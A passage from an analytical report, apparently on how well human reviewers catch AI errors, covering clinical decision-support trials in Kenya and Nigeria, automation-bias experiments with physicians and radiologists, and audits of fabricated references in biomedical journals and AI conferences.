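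The evidence on safety is also thin. Fourteen patients in the AI group and 17 in the control group died or went into hospital, and independent reviewers attributed none of these cases to the tool. With so few events, the trial can't rule out rare harms, but it gives some reassurance that AI Consult did not cause a large increase in treatment failures compared with the care these patients would otherwise have received.

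### Better notes or better care

The clearest gains were again in the records. The Kenyan physicians reviewed 2,000 visits, and the odds of a better rating for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes were about 70% higher with the tool. The University of Birmingham, where several of the researchers work, reported this result under the headline *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*.

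The trial found no clear difference in how clinicians prescribed malaria drugs or antibiotics for fever, or in how they diagnosed and treated high blood pressure. Some of these more specific measures should have changed if decisions improved as much as the ratings suggest, although some of the comparisons involved few patients. Spending on antibiotics did fall by about 15 US cents per patient, more than the four cents per patient that the model cost to run.

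*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether better notes mean better care at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. Community health workers wrote a care plan for each patient, read an LLM's feedback and revised the plan if they wished. A physician then examined and treated the same patient, and later rated both versions of the plan without knowing which was which. Unlike someone reading only the notes, this physician knew what the health worker had failed to ask or write down.

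The health workers liked the feedback and changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients. Academic physicians who read only the notes preferred the revised plans, but the physicians who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement. After the feedback, health workers ordered fewer malaria tests that would have come back negative, but more urinary infection and anaemia tests that would have. They did not detect significantly more disease.

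This is a strong reason to discount, but not dismiss, the gains in Penda's records. The Nigerian health workers train mainly for outreach and basic care, and most said that outside the study they would have referred the patient to a physician. Penda's clinical officers train to treat patients themselves, so they may be better at judging which advice to take. Penda had also spent a year adapting its software. Still, both Kenyan studies judged the quality of care largely from notes. The only study here that compared readers of notes with physicians who had examined the patients found that the two groups disagreed.

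### A thousand red alerts

Agweyu and colleagues also had the physicians examine 1,000 red alerts from the trial. The physicians rated 918 as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, 40 as neutral and 42 as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice in full 19.5% of the time, followed part of it 57.3% of the time and ignored it 23.2% of the time. The physicians considered the clinician's choice justified in only 28.4% of cases.

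| What the clinician did | Alerts | Choice judged justified |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the advice in full | 195 | 180 (92%) |
| Followed part of it | 573 | 86 (15%) |
| Ignored it | 232 | 18 (8%) |

In 701 of the 716 choices that the physicians considered unjustified, clinicians followed only part of the advice or none of it. Their main failure was not acting on good advice, though they sometimes accepted bad advice.

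Some of those choices may have been more sensible than they looked. The physicians could not see whether the patient had refused a test or could not afford a drug. In a survey for the 2025 study, one clinician complained of getting red alerts for prescribing injections even after noting that the patient was vomiting everything. Some of the alerts that clinicians did not act on may also have been wrong. In the same study, among visits where the last verdict on the diagnosis was red, or would have been if the clinician had had the tool, the physicians found a diagnostic error in only 46%. They also found a treatment error in 34% of the visits where the last verdict on treatment was green, so a green tick is weak evidence that the treatment is right.

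An AI reviewer that can only give advice catches an error in two steps. If *f* is the share of errors it flags and *a* is the share of flagged errors that the clinician then corrects, the share it catches is

d = f × a

Suppose, for illustration, that the tool flags 80% of errors and clinicians correct a quarter of those, so clinicians correct 20% of all errors. Flagging every error would raise this to only 25%, while getting clinicians to correct three quarters of the errors already flagged would raise it to 60%. The 19.5% figure understates how much clinicians at Penda correct, because following part of the advice can fix the worst of a problem, but nobody measured how often it did.

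### Getting clinicians to respond

Penda had run into this problem a few months before the trial. In the first weeks of the 2025 study, 35% to 40% of visits with the tool ended with an unresolved red alert, about the same as without it. Penda's staff watched clinicians at work and found that the software was often too slow. Some clinicians also wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicines, when it was too late to act on an alert.

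Penda made the software faster and coached clinicians to write notes during the visit. It appointed a respected colleague at each clinic to promote the tool, and told clinicians how their rate of unresolved alerts compared with their peers'. The rate fell to 20% with the tool and stayed at about 40% without it. The reduction in treatment errors grew from 4.3% in the first month to 12.7% in the period after that. But the clinicians with the most unresolved alerts got worse towards the end, and Korom and colleagues suspect that they had generally disengaged.

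In the first month, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen came to a clinician who had AI Consult. The model produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the baby's breathing. The baby died, and Penda could not establish whether the clinician had seen the alerts, which did not yet display reliably. A young adult with chest pain also died after seeing a clinician in the group without the tool, where the software had logged several red alerts that nobody could see. Penda's reviewers thought that acting on the alerts might have prevented both deaths.

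The researchers offered no extra incentives to use the tool in the later trial because they wanted to test it under ordinary conditions. This may be one reason clinicians acted on so few alerts in full. Clinicians also had little time to reopen a decision and act on the AI reviewer's advice, with a median of 11 minutes per patient in both groups.

An earlier version of AI Consult, which worked only when the clinician pressed a button, did worse in both respects. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, reviewed 1,469 visits from 2024 in which clinicians had used it, and found harmful advice in 7.8%. Clinicians adopted 58% of the harmful advice at least in part, but when their own first notes contained a risk, the tool reduced it in only 22% of visits. The comparison may be unfair to the clinicians, because in many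 of the most serious cases the model had endorsed a mistake already in the notes, so a clinician who changed nothing could count as having adopted the advice.

### How far Penda's results carry

Penda is short of senior doctors but well equipped in other ways. It has had electronic records since 2017, and its clinics have laboratories and pharmacies. Before it used LLMs, a simpler system of automatic reminders, together with other quality work, raised adherence to national guidelines from 40% to over 90% within a year. Its managers can see the results of more than 8,000 model calls a day. Gaube and colleagues say institutions need this kind of monitoring over weeks and months, as well as people who check single outputs, but few small clinics anywhere have it. Penda's results therefore suggest that AI does not always do harm where senior staff are scarce, but they are much weaker evidence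 about places that lack these other resources too.

Researchers who worked on both the trial and the 2024 review have suggested opposite things about poorer clinics. In the trial paper, they write that a poorer clinic might benefit more, because Penda's high standards left less room for improvement. In the review, they stress that clinicians could act on the advice only because Penda had the necessary drugs, tests and training. Both points could be right, since a poorer clinic probably makes more errors for an AI reviewer to flag, but its staff can do less about them. Advice to order a blood count doesn't help if the nearest laboratory is a day away, and a clinic that keeps its records on paper can't use AI Consult.

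GPT-4o is also long out of date. Penda chose it partly for speed, and current models would probably give fewer wrong alerts and miss fewer errors. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that model performance was "no longer the limiting factor", which fits the 1,000 alerts but not the Nigerian results. In Kano, the LLM's suggestions on tests and prescriptions were about as likely to move a plan away from the physician's as towards it, and health workers were only slightly better than chance at picking the useful ones. Giving the LLM the symptoms the physician had noted improved its feedback, but closed only a small part of the gap between the health workers' plans and the physician's. A better model might have done more with the same notes.

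Most other research in the region still tests models on written questions. Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues compared five newer models with Kenyan clinicians on 507 written cases (*Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*, 2026). Rutunda, Williams and colleagues built a test from 5,609 questions that community health workers in Rwanda contributed (*Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*). Such tests can show whether a model gives the right answer, but not whether a health worker with patients waiting would act on it.

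A second Rwandan project is closer to real care. *Assessing the potential utility of large language models* (Menon, Shimelash and colleagues, 2025) describes a plan to record conversations between community health workers and patients in two districts, Nyabihu and Musanze, and assess whether LLMs could improve referrals and treatment plans. These health workers often have no formal clinical training, so their situation is closer than that of Penda's clinical officers to the weak settings the claim is about. But the study is observational, so a randomised trial would still be needed to show whether patients do better when health workers have the tool.

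## Pakistan: trained physicians given wrong AI advice

Penda's clinicians often ignored correct alerts. Two trials in Pakistan tested the opposite failure, physicians accepting wrong advice. The researchers planted the errors, so they knew which advice was wrong. Similar experiments with radiologists and pathologists make it possible to compare how well different parts of oversight capacity, such as training, experience, time and tools, protect reviewers.

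### Twenty hours of training

Between June and August 2025, 44 physicians from several Pakistani medical institutions each worked through six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed a 20-hour course on what LLMs can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers critically. Each case came with a diagnostic recommendation from GPT-4o. The physicians could consult or ignore it, and could also use their ordinary reference sources. Half of the physicians got sound recommendations for all six cases. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into three of the six.

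Three physicians graded the answers without knowing which group they came from. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports an average score of 84.9% with sound advice and 73.3% with flawed advice, an adjusted difference of 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with sound advice and 76.1% with flawed advice, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6).

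These averages understate the effect of the errors, because the second group also had three cases with sound advice. If both groups did equally well on those three, the second group's first choice was right in about 62% of the cases with flawed advice. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of the physicians in each group consulted ChatGPT, so the drop in accuracy was probably larger among those who did.

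Automation bias explains only part of the gap, because the trial compared bad advice with good advice and had no group without AI. A physician who recognised and ignored a bad recommendation would still have missed the help that the other group got. Suppose physicians diagnose a case correctly 75% of the time on their own, 90% with good advice and 60% with bad advice. A trial of this design would find a gap of 30 percentage points, but the bad advice would have caused only half of it.

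*Augmentation or erosion?* reports an earlier trial in which 50 physicians worked through complex cases with or without GPT-4. The median score was 76% with it and 74% without it, although the model alone scored 92%. If physicians gain so little from a good model, most of the loss in Pakistan may have come from following bad advice rather than from missing good advice. The comparison is loose, since the physicians in the earlier trial had to prompt the model themselves and those in Pakistan got a finished recommendation.

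The trial also can't show whether the training helped, because every participant had it. Untrained physicians might have done worse. It shows only that 20 hours of training did not fully protect these physicians from wrong AI advice. People who complete such a course are also probably more interested in AI than most of their colleagues.

A short warning might have been enough for the judge in Vijayawada, who could have looked up her citations. The Pakistani physicians had already had such a warning, but they had no quick way to tell which recommendations were wrong, because checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. The problem may not be specific to AI, in which case a course on the weaknesses of LLMs would not solve it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which the same wrong advice impaired physicians' accuracy about as much when they thought it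 came from a human expert.

### Years of experience

The best-known test of experience is a 2023 study by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, *Automation Bias in Mammography*. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. For each one, they saw a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI system, but the researchers had made up the suggestions. The first ten were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

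| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestion was wrong, the most experienced readers were right more than twice as often as the least experienced, though all three groups were within three points of each other when it was right. A hospital that judged its readers only on cases where the suggestion was right would conclude that experience hardly matters.

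The last column is roughly the share of errors that a reviewer catches, *d* in the escape-rate formula. Out of 100 wrong suggestions, about 80 would get past an inexperienced reader and 55 past a very experienced one. Replacing every junior reader with a senior one would reduce the number of errors that get through by only about a third.

This experiment also had no readings without AI, so some of those mammograms may simply have been hard to read. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine radiologists in Munich read the same 20 brain scans with and without a commercial AI tool, at least four weeks apart. In ten of the scans, the tool had made a real error, marking a normal blood vessel as an aneurysm, a dangerous bulge in an artery.

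Without the tool, the three least experienced readers were certain in 63% of their readings that the marked spot was normal. With it, that share fell to 23%, and they recommended 21 follow-up MRI scans instead of nine. For the three most experienced readers, the share was 63% both times. These groups are very small, and the researchers made automation bias more likely by telling everyone to look at the AI's marks first and showing them five correct examples beforehand.

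The residents also gained the most from the tool. They found 69% of the real aneurysms without it and all of them with it, while the other two groups had found nearly all of them anyway. Inexperienced reviewers seem to take more of whatever the AI offers, good or bad, so whether they benefit depends on how often it is right. If correct advice raises a reviewer's accuracy by *g* points and wrong advice lowers it by *l* points, the reviewer benefits on average only when

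share of advice that is right > l ÷ (g + l)

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, measured both quantities in 623 people without medical training, who had to tell melanoma, a skin cancer, from harmless moles. With an LLM explaining the AI's prediction, their accuracy rose by 13.4 points when the prediction was right and fell by 21.1 points when it was wrong. The AI therefore had to be right about 61% of the time for users to break even. Its predictions in the experiment were right 83% of the time, so users were more accurate overall with its help. But this calculation treats all mistakes alike, and a missed melanoma is much worse than a needless appointment.

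The same study is often cited as good news about doctors. Wrong AI predictions barely changed the accuracy of 153 primary care physicians, who had the harder task of naming the skin disease in a photograph. Xu and colleagues attribute this to expertise. In an interview with Columbia DBMI, Xu said that an expert can evaluate an explanation against existing knowledge, whereas a less experienced user may treat it as part of the evidence.

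A less flattering explanation is that wrong advice could hardly lower the physicians' accuracy, because their first-choice diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time without AI. The study's measure of deference is also affected by this low accuracy. It counts as deferential anyone who was never right when the AI was wrong, and each physician saw only two or three wrong predictions. A physician who ignored the AI completely and had an 11.5% chance of being right on each image would still be classed as deferential about three times in four. This weakens the comparison with 320 medical students, who were classed as deferential more often. It also weakens the finding, highlighted in Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, that the most deferential users were the worst at the task without AI.

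Experience may protect less when the AI misses something than when it gives wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which ten working breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For the cancers that the AI failed to mark, their median detection rate was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. Unlike a wrong mark, a missing one gives readers nothing to disagree with, and they may take it to mean that there is nothing to look for.

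### Ten seconds per image

Evidence that overloaded reviewers rely more on AI would support the claim more directly than evidence about training, but neither Pakistani trial varied how much time physicians had. The trial that gave physicians wrong AI advice allowed 12.5 minutes per case, close to the median visit at Penda, but its physicians did not have to examine patients.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) did vary time pressure. In the study, 28 pathology staff, nearly all of them pathologists, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images. Laboratories need this figure because some DNA tests are unreliable when it is too low. The participants judged 20 images alone and, two weeks later, the same images with an AI estimate. In each session, half the images had a ten-second countdown. The AI was a working system that made substantial errors on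 about half the images.

Participants abandoned a correct judgment for the AI's wrong one in 19 of 280 assessments, or about 7%, both with and without the countdown. A judgment counted as correct if it was on the right side of 25%, the level that one common DNA test requires. When participants did give in to wrong advice, their estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points under time pressure, compared with 19.4 without it. Their overall reliance on the AI also rose under time pressure, from an average of 0.48 to 0.54 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the AI and 1 means adopting its answer.

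Reliance, however, fell with experience, by 0.06 for each step up a four-point scale from under five years in the field to over 15. The difference across the whole scale is therefore about three times the effect of the countdown, although only two participants had under five years' experience.

The AI reduced the average error both with the countdown (from 15.3 points to 12.2) and without it (from 13.6 to 11.7), so more reliance was not simply worse. The result was less favourable on the 25% question, where 38 of the 67 switches to the AI's side of the line were from right to wrong. Some of these switches may have had nothing to do with the AI, since people's estimates of the same image can differ after two weeks, and nobody repeated the task without AI to measure this.

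Rosbach and colleagues point out that time pressure in a real laboratory comes from the number of cases, whereas the experiment used an on-screen clock. A few minutes at ten seconds per image is a poor imitation of the last hour of a long shift. With 19 cases on each side, the experiment could also have missed a moderate increase in how often people gave in to wrong AI advice. The experiment therefore offers limited support for the idea that hurried reviewers are worse at catching AI errors, and there is still little evidence about tired reviewers.

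### A traffic light from three models

The second Pakistani trial tested a way to reduce physicians' over-reliance on AI advice. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) gave 72 AI-trained physicians six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained planted errors. This time both groups got the flawed advice, but one group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and a coloured warning light for each recommendation.

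According to the trial's registration, as reproduced on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, the software sets the light by averaging the confidence ratings that three LLMs (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) give the recommendation. The light is red if the average is below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it is at or above that level but below 100%, and green only at 100%. The table illustrates this with invented numbers, including a usual accuracy of 85%.

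| What the models notice | GPT-5.1 | Claude | Gemini | Average | Light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three doubt the advice | 60% | 50% | 40% | 50% | Red |
| Only GPT-5.1 trusts it | 95% | 60% | 70% | 75% | Red |
| Only Gemini sees the error | 100% | 98% | 60% | 86% | Orange |
| All three share the error | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | Green |

Qazi and colleagues report that physicians with the light scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those without it (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The first-choice diagnosis counts heavily in this score. It earns up to 18 points, while each plausible diagnosis or correct finding earns one, according to the scoring rules on Syfrah (2026), a site that lists clinical trials. The improvement is about half the size of the loss in the 2025 trial, but the two trials used different physicians and a different model, so we can't conclude that the light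 recovers half of the loss. The physicians also saw both cues together, and either one might account for most of the improvement.

The light misleads physicians when the models agree on a wrong answer. In the last row of the table, the physician sees green next to a wrong diagnosis and is probably less likely to question it than with no light at all. Averaging can also hide one model's low figure. In the third row, Gemini's figure correctly flags a serious problem, but the physician sees the same orange light that would accompany most sound advice. Showing the lowest of the three figures would avoid this but cause more false alarms, and clinicians in the Kenyan clinics left many alerts unresolved.

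This tool probably catches planted errors more easily than natural ones. One of its three checkers, GPT-5.1, also wrote the advice. It can detect an error inserted by a researcher as well as any other model can, but it is more likely to assign high confidence to a mistake it made itself, and the other two checkers may have learned the same mistake from similar training data. A fair test would use errors the model really made, and report how often the light was red for those errors and how often for sound advice.

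Even so, the light is the most practical protection in these experiments for a clinic with few staff. It takes only a few extra model calls and no second physician, whereas experience takes years to acquire. It can also show a busy physician which cases need attention.

How AI advice is presented also matters, but the evidence is less consistent. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* reports an experiment with 101 American radiologists. Step-by-step reasoning from an LLM improved their diagnoses the most, while a list of possible diagnoses made them more likely to follow wrong advice. In Xu and colleagues' study, physicians gained the most from a prediction alone and the least from LLM explanations, though that difference could be due to chance. Physicians in that study who saw an LLM's explanation before making their own diagnosis deferred to it 19 percentage points more often,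 but the order made no clear difference to their final accuracy.

### Are physicians in Pakistan easier to mislead?

Nothing in the two trials suggests that physicians in Pakistan are more easily misled by wrong AI advice than clinicians in richer countries. Neither trial included a comparison group from a richer health system, and studies of trainees in Munich and screening readers in Britain also found large effects. If the estimate of 62% is about right, the Pakistani physicians still correctly diagnosed most of the cases in which the AI advice was flawed. The most experienced radiologists in the mammography study were right in 45.5% of such cases, but the tasks differ too much to rank the two groups.

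The experiments are also a poor guide to how many errors get past reviewers in practice. Half of the recommendations in the Pakistani trials' flawed sets were wrong, as were 30% of the later suggestions in the mammography study, far more than a hospital would tolerate. Reviewers who see that many errors may become suspicious, while those who see one in a hundred may stop looking, so catch rates in real use could well be lower. But real patients, unlike written cases, can get worse or return with a new symptom, which often gives a physician a second chance to notice a mistake. Better models will make fewer errors, but the results on planted errors don't depend on how good the model is.

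If inexperienced reviewers catch fewer errors everywhere, places that rely on them will let more errors through, even if their staff are no more gullible than others with the same experience. A clinic run by one recent graduate would have this problem whether it is in Lahore or rural Montana. To find out whether the health system adds to the problem, researchers would have to give the same flawed cases to equally experienced physicians in both places, with access to their usual colleagues, tests and reference sources.

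## Scientific publishing: fabricated references past expert reviewers

Researchers can test the claim more directly in scientific publishing than in the courts or clinics. References stay in print, so researchers can count the invented ones whether or not a reviewer noticed them. They can also apply the same search to thousands of journals, from obscure to famous. This removes most of the surveillance bias that distorts the court figures.

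A paper usually passes several layers of review. The authors check their manuscript, and many then post it on a preprint server, a website for papers that no journal has accepted yet. Moderators there screen out unsuitable submissions. A journal editor sends the paper to a few researchers in the field, who recommend whether to publish it. In computer science, large annual conferences do much of this reviewing, and a paper at a leading one can establish a researcher's career.

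### How an audit checks a reference

Reference-checking software extracts each entry in a paper's reference list and splits it into title, authors, journal, year and any identifier, such as a DOI (a code that links to a specific publication). It then searches databases for the title, or follows the identifier and compares the result with the entry. If it finds no close match, it flags the reference.

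Many flags are false alarms. The software may misread a PDF, an author may have translated a foreign title into English, or the databases may not list an old report. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) re-examines 50 surveys of LLM research. Its first version had put the rate of fabricated references at 17%, but the rate fell to about 0.14% when the researchers read the reference lists from the papers' source files instead. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of computing education research, found that most suspicious references were real works with mismatched or irregular details, though thirty were fabricated.

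Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, tried five checking tools on 104 references that they had verified by hand.

| Tool | Problem references found (of 33) | Real references wrongly flagged (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

The two tools that found nearly every problem also flagged about half of the real references. At that rate, a paper with 40 real references would produce about 20 false alarms. The references came from only three documents, so the rates may be very different in other documents.

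One remedy is to check every flag by hand. For *GhostCite*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) ran 2.2 million references from eight leading AI and computer security conferences through their software, which flagged 2,530. Sixteen people spent about a month checking these and confirmed only 739 as invalid. Of those, 603 were untraceable and the rest had seriously wrong details.

### An estimate of 147,000 in one year

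Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, estimated the rate of fabricated references without judging each reference individually. Software fails to match some genuine references every year, so they measured the failure rate before LLMs became common and attributed any later increase to fabrication. For example, if 1.0% of references had failed to match before 2023 and 1.3% did afterwards, the estimated fabrication rate would be 0.3%.

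One audit covered 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from three preprint servers and a 10% sample of PubMed Central, a free archive of mostly peer-reviewed biomedical articles. A first title search matched 95.1% of the references. An LLM then removed entries that were not academic works and repaired garbled titles, which left 1.54% unmatched. A Google Scholar search found some of those. The share of unmatched references was fairly stable until late 2022 and rose fastest from mid-2024.

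| Source | Main fields | Estimated share of references fabricated, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Physics, mathematics, computing | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | Biology | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | Social sciences, law | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | Biomedicine | 0.27% | 8,140 |

If the trend continued to December, the total for 2025 is 146,932. Almost two thirds of the August figure comes from PubMed Central, where most articles have been peer reviewed. The rate there is slightly higher than among bioRxiv's preprints, which no journal's reviewers have approved. This comparison gives no sign that peer review is a strong filter against fabricated references, but it doesn't prove that review is useless against them, because authors in medicine and biology may differ in how much they use LLMs.

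The method would also count references that became harder to match after 2022 for other reasons, such as recent papers citing recent work that databases may not list yet. But a reference with a real title and invented authors passes the test, which is one reason Zhao and colleagues consider their estimate a lower bound. They also found higher rates in the arXiv subfields whose abstracts showed more signs of LLM writing (correlation 0.44), which supports LLMs as the main cause.

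### Why a study in The Lancet counted only 4,046

Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues audited 2.5 million PubMed Central papers published between January 2023 and February 2026 and found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 of them. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), the share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026.

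Zhao's team estimated twice as many in the same archive in a single month. It is fairer to compare rates per paper. Topaz's team found 51 fabricated references per 10,000 papers at the end of 2025. Papers in Zhao's sample had about 51 references each, so if 0.27% of references were fabricated, that is nearly 1,400 per 10,000 papers, or 27 times the rate Topaz's team found.

Most of the gap probably comes from how the two teams searched. Topaz's team started from identifiers, so they could check only the references that had one, 97.1 million of about 125.6 million. An invented reference has no real record to take an identifier from, so many of the fakes are probably among the 28 million that the audit skipped. The team also filtered out doubtful cases and counted a reference as fabricated only if its title was missing from all four databases they searched. They counted individual references,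 with a precision of 91%, while Zhao's team estimated an excess. The true number for PubMed Central probably lies between the two figures.

Both audits found a steep rise from 2024. Topaz's team cautions that LLMs may not be the only cause. Paper mills, businesses that sell fraudulent or poor manuscripts, may have become more active, and changes in which journals the archive covers could also have contributed.

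### Weak journals and strong ones

Zhao and colleagues sorted the journals in their PubMed Central sample into ten groups by scientific impact. The rate of fabricated references was markedly higher in the lowest tenth than in the rest, and markedly lower in the highest tenth. Across the middle groups, it varied between 0.11% and 0.24% with no clear trend, so journals in this range that were well above the median were about as likely to print a fabricated reference as those well below it. This pattern only partly fits the explanation that errors get through mainly where there is the least capacity to check. If that were the whole explanation, the rate should rise steadily as impact falls.

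The paper's text doesn't include rates for the top and bottom groups. If the bottom group's rate is above the whole middle range and the top group's is below it, the bottom rate is at least 2.2 times the top rate, and the word "markedly" suggests a wider gap.

The lowest tenth can have a higher rate without containing most of the fabricated references. If all ten groups contained equally many references and the middle eight averaged 0.17%, the lowest tenth would need a rate of about 1.4%, eight times that of a typical middle group, to account for half of all fabricated references. That is possible, since SSRN's rate was 1.91%, but peer review at these journals would then be stopping very few fabricated references.

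Impact is also an imperfect measure of a journal's capacity to check papers. Leading journals can afford more editorial staff, but they also attract experienced authors with reputations to protect. Their lower rate of fabricated references could come from cleaner manuscripts instead of better checking. Somebody would have to audit the manuscripts as submitted to separate the two.

Rates of likely fabricated references differ more clearly between authors than between journals. Zhao and colleagues compared papers containing likely fabrications with others from the same field and time. Before 2023, the last authors on the affected papers, often the senior members of their teams, had published 62% fewer papers on arXiv, 73% fewer on SSRN and 27% fewer in PubMed Central. Rates were also higher among people writing alone or in small teams. A newcomer knows the literature less well, and someone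 writing alone has no co-author to ask about an unfamiliar title.

This fits the claim, but it concerns authors' review of their own work, before a journal is involved. It may also reflect heavier use of LLMs by junior researchers, just as the many invented cases filed by people without lawyers may reflect how often those people use AI. By 2025, researchers whose papers contained fabricated references had almost caught up with their peers in output, so the group most likely to introduce them was also producing papers faster than before.

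### What moderators and journals remove

Zhao and colleagues also obtained 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv's moderators had rejected. By August 2025, about 2.2% of the references in these manuscripts were fabricated, 4.5 times the rate in accepted manuscripts. Even so, 78.8% of fabricated references got past the moderators. In the escape-rate formula, that is a catch rate of 21%, which is respectable given that the moderators were not trying to check references and presumably rejected most of these manuscripts for other faults.

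Journals seem to do no better. The researchers took 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references and checked their published versions, which still contained 85.3% of the fabricated references. If a manuscript went through both layers, and each independently missed fabricated references at these rates, 67% of them would remain. But the 85.3% figure excludes preprints that journals rejected, so editors and reviewers may stop more fabricated references than it suggests.

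Publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the published papers found to contain fabricated references at the time of Topaz's audit, according to the University of Eastern Finland's *International AI-assisted audit finds fabricated references*.

### Invented references at the top AI conferences

NeurIPS is one of the most prestigious AI conferences, and many of its reviewers are LLM researchers. GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI text and false references, scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 papers accepted for the 2025 meeting. It reported 100 invented references in 53 of the scanned papers (1.1%). Three to five experts had reviewed each paper, according to *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026).

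Ansari classified 66 of the 100 references as complete inventions and 27 as mixtures of real and false details. In four, the main fault was a genuine identifier that belonged to a different paper, so a reviewer who clicked the link would find a real paper. One reference named its author as "Firstname Lastname", and another was by John Smith and Jane Doe. A reviewer wouldn't need expertise in machine learning to be suspicious of those two, so probably none of the reviewers read that far down the reference list.

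The NeurIPS board told Goldman that it had instructed reviewers in 2025 to flag hallucinations (*NeurIPS, one of the world's top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers*, 2026). It added that a wrong reference does not necessarily invalidate a paper, since the authors may only have asked an LLM to format a real one.

Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026) found far more in *Phantom References*: in 2025, roughly one in twenty papers at NeurIPS and at USENIX Security, a leading computer security conference, contained at least two likely fabricated references.

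| Audit | Period | What counts as an error | NeurIPS papers affected | USENIX Security papers affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | 2020–2025 | Untraceable work or seriously wrong title | 1.5% with at least one | 0.6% with at least one |
| GPTZero | 2025 | Probable AI invention, checked by a person | 1.1% with at least one | Not covered |
| Russinovich and colleagues | 2025 | Non-existent work or substantially wrong authors | About 5% with at least two | About 5% with at least two |

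Part of the difference arises because Russinovich and colleagues count references that give a real title with the wrong authors, while Xu and colleagues match only titles and so do not count them. False alarms may explain some of the rest, because the audit used RefChecker, which flagged half of the real references in Badalova and Mayr's small test. The audit searched the web again for unresolved cases, but its figure of one in twenty is still less reliable than GPTZero's 1.1%.

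Not all of these errors are new. Xu and colleagues found invalid references in an average of 0.89% of papers across the eight conferences from 2020 to 2024, and in 1.61% in 2025, so more than half of the 2025 rate would have been normal in earlier years. Sixteen papers cited the same AI study under a wrong title, probably because the "cite" button on a popular reviewing website supplied that title.

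Even so, invented references clearly got into prestigious venues. GPTZero's rate for NeurIPS is five times the share of biomedical papers that Topaz's team found affected in 2025, though the methods differ and computer scientists use LLMs heavily. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) also found invented references in nearly 300 papers from three language technology conferences over two years. Half of these papers were at the most recent conference, EMNLP 2025.

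### Whether reviewers lacked time or expertise

NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reports that main-track submissions rose from 9,467 in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025, when 20,518 people reviewed them. Each paper received at least three reviews, so reviewers averaged about 3.2 papers or more. For ICLR 2026, another leading AI conference, 18,054 reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews, an average of 4.2 each.

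The papers that Xu and colleagues audited had an average of 39 references. At two minutes per look-up, checking them all would take 78 minutes per paper, or about five and a half hours across a typical ICLR reviewer's assigned papers. That is a lot of extra work for a volunteer, and most of it would be wasted because about four reviewers would look up the same references.

Reviewers were also short of expertise. The NeurIPS chairs write that growth on this scale brings in less experienced reviewers and that some may not be qualified in the topics they are given. A specialist might notice a made-up paper from a small subfield that an outsider would miss. The submission figures therefore don't establish that reviewers lacked only time. But anyone can search for a title, so a lack of expertise is a poor explanation for why reviewers missed references that appear in no database.

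Many reviewers may not have seen checking references as their job. Of the 30 reviewers Xu and colleagues surveyed, 23 did not check references thoroughly and 24 had never suspected a fake. Among all 94 respondents, 91.5% said authors were primarily responsible for accurate citations, and 3.2% said reviewers were. A reviewer who sees the job this way would probably use extra time to read the experiments more closely rather than to check the references. How reviewers see their job therefore matters as well as their capacity, as it did for the staff who processed Australia's Robodebt notices.

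Checking references automatically was affordable. In one large scan, the check by Russinovich and colleagues cost about four cents per paper, so a first pass over every main-track submission to NeurIPS 2025 would have cost less than $900. Sorting out the false alarms would have cost far more.

### Automatic checks before publication

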